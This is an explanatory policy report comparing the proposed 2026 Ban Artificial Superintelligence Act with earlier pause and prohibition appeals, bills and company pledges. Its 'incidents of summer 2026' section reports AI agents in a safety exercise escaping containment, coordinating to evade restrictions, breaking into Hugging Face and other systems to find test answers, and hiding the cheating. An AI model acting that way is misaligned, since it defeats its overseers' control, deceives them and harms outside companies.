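# The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act compared with earlier calls to prohibit superintelligence

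## What is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and where does it stand?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a proposed United States law that would permanently ban anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. It would also halt work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department has written safety rules for them. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 with a one-page summary. They published the bill's text on 23 September, and it differs from the summary in places. By early December Congress had not voted on the bill, and it was unclear whether the sponsors had formally filed it.

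The bill follows two earlier appeals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the largest AI models (the 2023 pause letter). In October 2025 it called for a prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence (the 2025 statement). Neither appeal came from an officeholder, and Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

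### Superintelligence, AGI and training compute

Writers on AI usually place superintelligence above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) treats both as theoretical, but some people in the industry think AGI is already here. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model named Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If he is right, a ban that starts just above human level would cover systems only slightly more capable than products already on sale, so its exact wording matters a great deal.

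There is no generally agreed test for either level. Lawmakers who want a more definite threshold often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training involves running vast amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. The relevant figure for this bill is 10^25 operations. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while 10,000 such processors running continuously would take between 11 and 12 days.

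Compute is appealing as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and the length of the run, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and two models trained with the same amount can differ widely in what they can do.

A prohibition, as used in this report, bars building a kind of system, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. A pause is a temporary halt with an exit condition, which is either a date or something that must happen before work may resume. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on "advanced AI systems", which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That number comes from a section-by-section summary that accompanied the bill text, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause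 AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Work on advanced AI could then resume under supervision.

### The five provisions

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their September 3 summary, listed five main provisions:

1. No person or organisation could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
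2. Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal regulator is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models.
3. A new cabinet-level agency, with a board of experts to advise it, would enforce the ban, monitor the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities, and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.
4. Companies that violate or evade the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.
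5. The United States would seek international agreements, and use tools such as export controls, to keep anyone anywhere from developing superintelligence.

"Corporate death penalty" usually means the forced dissolution of a company, though the sponsors did not define it in the summary. They compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill text of 23 September keeps this outline, makes the agency a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and adds further rules. Roll Call reported that firms would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing one to the public. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter permitting it to do so. Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics",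 abilities that the sponsors regard as warning signs. These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Sanders and Casar also changed the central definition. The definition in the September 3 summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance, but the one in the bill text, as Stan describes it, covers only systems that outperform humans. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

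### The incidents of summer 2026

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to recent events, most of which involved AI agents, programs that use a model to act on their own over many steps, for instance by running code or using websites. The 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. The companies disclosed these cases themselves, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). Sanders had already raised the matter in an August letter asking the heads of the three companies to pause AI development.

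The release describes only the OpenAI case in much detail. More than 1,000 of the company's agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and coordinated to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios reports that the agents were taking part in a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that it went against their instructions.

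By that account, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which is much less alarming than the overthrow of governments that the sponsors warn about. But they also escaped an environment built to contain them and broke into a real company. The delay is perhaps the hardest part to dismiss, because a developer cannot stop behaviour it has not seen. The messages quoted by Sanders's office, such as "We should obey collective", are weaker evidence. The office, which is promoting the bill, chose a handful from tens of thousands, so nobody can judge from them how typical they were.

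The release gives no comparable details for Anthropic or Meta. In September, after the release came out, AI companies disclosed further incidents in which agents breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The public depends heavily on the companies to learn of such incidents, and on 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute complained in a letter to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about loss of control over unreleased models. The letter, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its partners, asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, but not a ban.

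Sanders and Casar also cite the use of AI to create new viruses, which they take as a sign that someone could use it to make biological weapons. Researchers directed that work, so the concern is that people might misuse a capable system, which could happen even if its developer had perfect control of it. The bill's list of precursor characteristics covers both misuse and loss of control, since it includes weapons design as well as deception and self-modification.

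### From announcement to law

Announcing a bill has no legal effect, even if a member of Congress publishes its full text. The formal process starts when a senator or representative introduces the bill by filing its text, and the chamber gives it a number beginning with S. in the Senate or H.R. in the House. A bill with sponsors in both chambers usually gets two numbers. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) from the law firm Steptoe, for example, lists a bill against fraudulent online advertising as both H.R. 7548 and S. 3774.

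The chamber then sends the bill to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend it and send it on to the full chamber, or may take no action. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A Congress lasts two years. Bills not enacted by the end lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next Congress.

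Sanders's earlier bill to stop the construction of data centres, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), recently went through the first of these steps. Its official text (S. 4214) shows that he introduced it on 25 March 2026 and that the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Many bills get no further than that. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), numbered S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. It went to the same committee, and as of mid-2026 Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no debate on the Senate floor.

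It is uncertain whether the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has been formally introduced, because reporters used the word "introduced" loosely. The Washington Examiner published *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) on 3 September, when the sponsors' release still called the legislation "forthcoming" and no text was public. Stan wrote that the two lawmakers introduced the bill on 23 September, and the sponsors used the same verb in the title of their new press release that day. But Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, wrote "rolling out", and the Associated Press story that ran as Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) used "unveiling".

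Roll Call, which specialises in Congress, gave the most exact description on the afternoon of 23 September, calling the proposal "as-yet unnumbered". A bill can receive a number within days, so that description establishes the proposal's status only on that date. But coverage from then to early December mentions no bill number, no committee and no cosponsor in Congress other than Sanders and Casar. Unless Congress.gov, the official register, shows that they have filed the bill, "published proposal" is a safer description than "introduced bill".

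Congress did little on AI in the weeks around the launch. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September. On 29 September, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump. A ban would ordinarily need Trump's signature, and a week before the accord he told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

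By December the discussion in Washington had moved to other bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December, and the Sanders and Casar bill was not one of them. All three would place a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless both chambers pass the ban by then, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

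The bill's text was published three and a half years after the first of the appeals it resembles. In the interval, AI companies promised to stop if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and senators introduced two bills. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act now quote those promises against the companies. This history also includes draft international agreements, which are most similar to the bill's fifth provision.

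| Date | Proposal | Form |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2023 pause letter | Open letter asking for a pause of at least six months |
| 2023 | Anthropic's pledge | Company promise to pause scaling or delay new models |
| 2025 | Meta's and OpenAI's pledges | Company promises to stop or halt development |
| 29 September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | Senate bill S. 2938, sent to committee |
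| 22 October 2025 | 2025 statement | Public statement asking for a prohibition |
| 25 March 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders) | Senate bill S. 4214, sent to committee |
| 3 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 3 summary | One-page outline |
| 23 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bill text | Legislative text, unnumbered on that date |

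## What did the public appeals of 2023 and 2025 ask for?

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 appeal asked companies to pause work they were already doing, while its 2025 appeal asked for a ban on superintelligence, which nobody had yet built.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asks all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories first learned of the letter when the institute invited them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date.

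The signatories first asked the labs for a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They did not say which governments or who would verify the pause. Without verification, a lab would be unwise to rely on a rival's announcement that it had stopped training large models. The institute thought the labs would like a pause themselves and might be continuing only because of competition. If so, a commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure on each.

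The pause's limit was hard to measure, because power is not a single quantity. In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute suggested using training compute as a stand-in, so that the pause could cover training runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so another lab could not have worked out exactly where the limit was. The bill also uses training compute, but sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. The institute also stressed that the pause would be narrow, leaving existing products on the market and allowing research on less powerful systems to continue.

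The letter called for labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It also lists wider tasks for developers and policymakers, including new AI regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute conceded that all this would take more than six months. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months but contains no rule for deciding how much longer it should last. A lab that resumed after six months would have strictly met that request, even if nobody had finished the protocols.

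One reason the signatories gave was that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They wrote that these systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and warned of propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs, and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people. They also argued that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions for everyone, an argument that reappeared in 2025 as a condition about public consent. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of compute, and the signatories replied that this point had arrived.

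The letter's precedents include human cloning and eugenics, which society has restrained. The institute's answers add the 1970s pause in recombinant DNA experiments, when scientists stopped, agreed on rules at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, and then resumed. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because the scientists who stopped were mostly academics with much less money at stake in the next experiment than AI companies had in 2023.

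More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, and the total has since reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute's list from that May includes Bengio, Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Elon Musk and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The letter leaked before the institute was ready to publish it widely, and pranksters added the names of some people who had never agreed to sign. The institute then tightened its checks and said that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

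### Six months without a pause

None of the major AI companies heeded the letter, O'Brien (2025) recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* when the institute launched its next appeal. Looking back after six months, Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the so-called pause had been "more like a firing gun". Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding an AI company to compete with the labs he was asking to stop, so his signature is poor evidence that anyone in the industry was ready to pause.

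Governments did more than the companies. The Future of Life Institute's own review, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), credits the European Union with strengthening its draft AI law and notes hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the White House also persuaded companies to make voluntary safety commitments, and Britain called a summit on the most advanced AI for November. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that the voluntary commitments were "not nearly up to the task". He placed his hopes in the summit and in US legislation in 2024. Axios noted that he now talked about slowing AI down, a looser aim than a six-month stop.

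Signatories disagreed about how much had changed in those six months. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, found the response of public officials encouraging. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, saw plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws, and no commitment from any major company to disclose its training data. Marcus's test is stricter, since a hearing does not oblige a lab to do anything.

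Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, said in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, since many had kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. Tegmark did not invent this purpose afterwards. Although the letter says "immediately", within days of publishing it the institute was already writing that the proposal could help to "channel the political will" for slower reforms. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had damaged the cause. He accused its writers of virtue signalling and told Axios that they had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. A pause could have delayed his own company's work, but the labs' behaviour is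 consistent with what he said. Other critics complained that talk of dangerous machine minds made chatbots sound more capable than they were.

### Two other appeals from 2023

A week after the date on the pause letter, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would also enforce the halt against countries outside the agreement, if necessary by bombing a data centre.

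That last point drew most of the attention, and it made the article easy to dismiss. But Yudkowsky addressed what to do about someone who refuses to stop, which the pause letter does not. He also saw that a fixed compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. His proposal is closer than the pause letter to the permanent half of the Sanders and Casar bill, though the sponsors do not propose air strikes.

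In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. In a single sentence of 22 words, the Center wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about, and it contains no ban, pause or other policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it, although he had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) pointed out that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

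Within about two months, the heads of the three leading labs had publicly agreed that their work might contribute to human extinction, without agreeing to stop any of it. Perhaps they thought a pause was the wrong remedy. Signing a sentence about priorities is also much easier than leaving expensive chips idle while a competitor trains its next model.

### The 2025 statement, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is nearly as short as the extinction sentence but does contain a demand. It begins "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and then gives two conditions that must hold before anyone lifts the prohibition.

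The 2025 statement sets no end date for the prohibition and does not say who should impose it. The 2023 letter asked AI labs to pause, and called on governments to step in if they did not. A company can pause voluntarily, but only a public authority can prohibit something for everyone, so the 2025 demand implies a law or a treaty.

The prohibition applies to "development", which includes work inside a lab long before any product reaches the public. Under the usual rules for medicines, by contrast, a company may develop and test a drug but may not sell it until a regulator agrees. Tegmark had asked for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration in 2023, and Albergotti pointed out to him that by the time there is an AI system to test, it may already be too late. Tegmark answered with the example of research on dangerous viruses, where governments control the experiments themselves.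 A rule against development follows from that answer, but the statement leaves open how much research toward superintelligence somebody may do before it counts as development.

The statement itself does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release for the launch, which its website now dates to March 2026 (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), leaves out "significantly" and has "most" instead of "essentially all". The difference hardly matters in a public appeal, but in a criminal law it could decide whether a particular system was legal.

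Before anyone lifts the prohibition, there must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Taken literally, the word "will" requires agreement that superintelligence would actually be developed safely, which is more demanding than agreement that it could be. A scientist might believe that safe superintelligence is possible in principle and still doubt that a particular company, hurrying to beat its rivals, would manage it. The signatories do not say which scientists count, how many must agree or what evidence should persuade them.

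There must also be "strong public buy-in". This condition is separate from the scientific one, so a system that every expert considered safe would stay illegal if the public did not want it. The statement again does not say how to measure whether the condition is met, which could be by an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. Nor does it say which country's public has to give its support. The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions a minimum, so nobody would be obliged to lift the prohibition once both were met.

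According to the rest of the context paragraph, AI tools may bring great benefits to health and prosperity, but many leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence within about a decade. People worry about losing their economic role, their freedoms and their control over events, about national security, and about extinction. The appeal's stated purpose is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures object. Common knowledge means that people hold a view and also know that others hold it, so they need not feel alone in saying it publicly. Tegmark had described his aim for the pause letter in similar terms.

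### The signatories

More than 800 public figures had signed when the news broke, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. The total passed 15,000 that day and was nearly 65,000 by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) puts the total at more than 120,000 after just over a month.

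Later signature counts conflict. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures in both February and August 2026, while the statement's own website showed 71,390 in July, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The reason for the difference is unclear. Both figures are more than twice the pause letter's total, but because anyone could sign online, they are a better measure of the campaign's reach than of public opinion.

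The range of signatories is more informative than their number. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, had not signed the pause letter but signed this time. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Other signatories included the retired admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; two prominent American evangelicals; an adviser to the Pope on AI; the Duke and Duchess of Sussex; and seven former members of Congress from both parties. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed as individuals. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but had not expected them to sign.

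The signatories did not all understand the text in the same way. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Tegmark said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it". Bengio wrote about how to advance safely toward superintelligence, as if it were a worthwhile goal, while Harari and the actor Stephen Fry thought the world did not need it. The two conditions let them sign together, because people who want superintelligence later can expect the conditions to be met one day, while people who never want it can assume they won't be. The two groups would disagree over a permanent ban like the one in the bill.

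### An appeal without a plan

Critics complained mostly about what the statement leaves out. It doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, how to tell whether a system is superintelligent, or how to establish that scientists agree or that the public consents. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier in 2025, argued that people liked signing it only because it was so vague, and that any workable version would be much less attractive. He thought somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was worldwide coordination, which would require an organisation powerful enough to stop everyone and might itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed this criticism and described the appeal as a letter to stop AI altogether.

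Ball also had a narrower objection, to the clause about safety. He could not see how researchers would show that superintelligence was safe if the law prevented them from developing it, and he said he would have kept quiet about a statement that ruled it out forever. Sanders and Casar's permanent ban avoids that problem, but his worry about a global enforcer still fully applies to it.

Supporters replied that the statement was never meant as a plan. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague declarations of intent, arguing that they show how many people care and that others can then work out specific policies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, agreed that much work remained. Tegmark compared the appeal to early demands to end child labour, which reformers could reasonably make before anyone had legally defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was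 far easier to regulate. The Center for AI Safety broadly sided with the supporters in its newsletter, saying that the breadth of the signatures would make it harder to dismiss concern about superintelligence as a fringe view.

This defence of the statement is fairly convincing, because the institute had announced its purpose in the context paragraph and the signatures serve it. But the comparison with child labour also helps the critics. Legislators who banned child labour had to choose an age, limit the hours and send inspectors into factories, and the early laws achieved little where nobody enforced them. Supporters can rightly say that these tasks come later, but anyone drafting a bill already has to deal with them.

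### From a pause to a prohibition

The most obvious reason for the change between 2023 and 2025 is that companies had ignored a voluntary request. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the labs had if anything sped up, and that safety and responsibility would have to be "imposed from the outside". He welcomed President Biden's order that developers share safety test results with the US government, the declaration that 28 countries had signed at the British summit, and the European Parliament's passage of the AI Act. He still considered the most powerful systems largely ungoverned. The American legislation he had hoped for in 2024 never passed, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

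By October 2025 Tegmark no longer expected the companies to restrain themselves. He told O'Brien that he sympathised with their leaders, who felt they had to keep going or be overtaken, and that he wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government "just steps in". Government action, the fallback in the pause letter, was now his main hope.

GPT-4 was also no longer a useful threshold by 2025. Several companies were selling stronger models, so a request to train nothing more powerful would have meant halting all of the industry's most advanced development. The companies had also begun to name superintelligence as their goal, which gave the institute a target that did not depend on any one product. Greg Otto of the news site CyberScoop reported that the organisers regarded the issue as more urgent than in 2023, and their press release cited experts who expected superintelligence in less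 than ten years. A six-month pause would do little about a danger that may be several years away and that nobody yet knows how to control.

The 2025 statement called for a prohibition, which lasts longer than a pause, but it covered much less than the 2023 pause letter. The letter asked labs to interrupt training that some of them were probably planning for that same year. The 2025 statement imposed no immediate duty on anyone, so a company could have supported it and gone on improving its chatbots, at least for a while. The launch material repeatedly praises AI tools for medicine and energy. That probably explains much of the wider support, since a signatory like the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt could ask for AI that helps cure diseases and oppose superintelligence in the same paragraph.

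The idea of a pause also persisted. Sanders quoted both of the institute's documents in his March 2026 bill on data centres. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

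## What had Congress, the sponsors and the companies already proposed?

Sanders's data centre bill, S. 4214, is the best-documented link between the Future of Life Institute's two appeals and the September ban. In the bill's opening findings, Sanders quotes the 2023 pause letter at length, including the line that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", and almost all of the 2025 statement. Findings set out the sponsor's reasons for a bill and impose no duties. The rest of S. 4214 is aimed at stopping the construction of data centres and never mentions superintelligence.

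### The data centre moratorium

Sanders announced the bill in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. It would ban building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones from the day it became law. The Senate text covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, if they have liquid cooling or racks designed for at least 20 kilowatts each. An inspector could check the power supply and cooling without knowing what software the machines were running.

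The freeze would last until Congress passed further laws. These would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, protect workers against losing their jobs to AI, and give them a share of the industry's wealth. They would also have to bar new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, and require them to create union jobs and win the consent of the surrounding communities. Construction could resume only if one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. A company could not meet these conditions by itself, however safe its models were, and because Congress passes little AI legislation, the freeze might well have lasted for years.

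Sanders also wanted to prevent the work from moving abroad. His bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws, with no exception for allies. Probably no country would have qualified on the first day, since the United States itself would not yet have passed such laws.

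In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor reported that the lawmakers said the moratorium would buy time for Congress to write federal rules. That description is more accurate than the one in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), where Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Companies could have gone on training models in the data centres they already had, and the freeze would have slowed them only as they ran short of computing power.

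### From buildings to models

In September Sanders shifted his focus from data centre construction to AI models. His office's 3 September release does not mention data centres or explain the sponsors' change of approach. The summer's incidents are a likely reason. OpenAI's agents escaped while running on existing machines, so a ban on new buildings would not have stopped them. A rule about models applies directly to what a system can do, and it separates the debate about human control from disputes over electricity bills and union jobs.

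Sanders's priorities had also shifted by September, when he put the loss of human control first. *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, his earlier article for the Guardian, listed questions for Congress that began with the power of billionaires and the future of jobs. He raised the loss of human control last, after recalling that Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. The warnings in S. 4214 have a similar balance. Six of the ten people he quotes or describes there are included for what they expect or plan to do about jobs, and only Hinton gives odds of human extinction (10 to 20 percent).

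The change may have lost him some popular support. More than 100 American communities had already stopped data centre construction by March, according to Sanders's office, and Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose the centres. The public is more likely to notice a data centre than a training run, because people can see the building from the road and its effect on their electricity bills. But the two bills don't conflict, so Sanders could pursue both.

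The quotations from the pause letter and the 2025 statement are also missing from the September release, which quotes AI companies instead. Roll Call's report on the bill text mentions neither document, but a reporter could easily leave out a bill's findings, so it is unclear whether the bill text cites them.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Developers would have to take part if they trained a system with more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. That is ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The energy secretary could propose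 a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

Under the US Senate bill, officials would put these systems through standardised and classified tests and bring in outside assessors. They would also attack the systems with methods at least as strong as real jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The developer would then receive a formal report. A company that deployed an advanced system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

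The programme would also collect data on the likelihood of accidents and abuses, including loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by adversaries, and "scheming", which usually means that an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objected that the list also covers damage to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets".

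Reason also wrote that developers would need the department's approval before deployment, which probably overstates what Hawley and Blumenthal asked for. Other summaries describe a duty to comply with the programme, mainly by taking part and handing over information. On that reading, a company could cooperate fully, do badly in the tests and still release its system. The Sanders and Casar bill text is stricter because it requires the new department's final approval. Hawley and Blumenthal's rule also applies only at deployment, so it might not cover an escape like that of OpenAI's agents, which happened during a safety exercise.

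Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a programme to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and recommend what to do if that seemed likely. Their bill, as introduced in the Senate, lists "potential nationalization", or government ownership, among the measures for "preventing or managing" superintelligence. Reason magazine found this ominous. The word "managing" could allow the government to own a superintelligence and keep it running, whereas Sanders and Casar want officials to supervise its destruction.

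The energy secretary would have 360 days from the bill's enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results. Hawley and Blumenthal therefore wanted evidence before Congress chose a policy, while Sanders and Casar chose the policy first, at least for superintelligence, and left the detailed rules for other advanced systems until after the pause had begun. The drawback of Hawley and Blumenthal's approach is that companies could keep building larger models while officials gathered evidence.

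Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has since put the programme into her own, much larger bill. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a programme with the same name in the same department, with the same duty to participate and the same bar on deployment. The match is close enough to serve as a benchmark for direct copying between bills.

### The companies' promises

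The sponsors presented their own bill as a way to hold AI companies "to their words". They quoted three promises in the September release:

| Company | Date of promise | Wording the sponsors quoted | When it would apply, according to the sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | If the technology outpaced the company's safeguards |
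| OpenAI | 2025 | "halt further development" | If the technology went beyond what the company could operate safely, unless safeguards were in place |
| Meta | 2025 | "stop development" | The same condition as for OpenAI |

All three promises are conditional, and each company would judge for itself whether its condition had been met. To act on its promise, a company would have to conclude that its own safeguards were inadequate, then give up revenue and perhaps its lead. The sponsors complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up its words. Casar told Roll Call that letting firms make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

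In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement's organisers later cited that decision against the company. The sponsors quoted the 2023 promise about half a year after Anthropic abandoned it, without mentioning the change or saying whether OpenAI's and Meta's promises were still in force. This was careless, but Anthropic's reversal supports their argument better than the original promise does, because it shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

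The claim that the bill enforces the companies' own promises is fair for one half of the bill, the pause, which resembles a promise to stop until safeguards are ready. But none of the quoted promises rules out superintelligence permanently. A company could keep them all and still build it if it believed its safeguards were good enough.

### The companies' calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Nine days after the sponsors announced their bill, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down so that safety measures could improve. The leaders of three rival developers, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman had criticised the pause letter in 2023, and Musk had signed it while founding a competitor.

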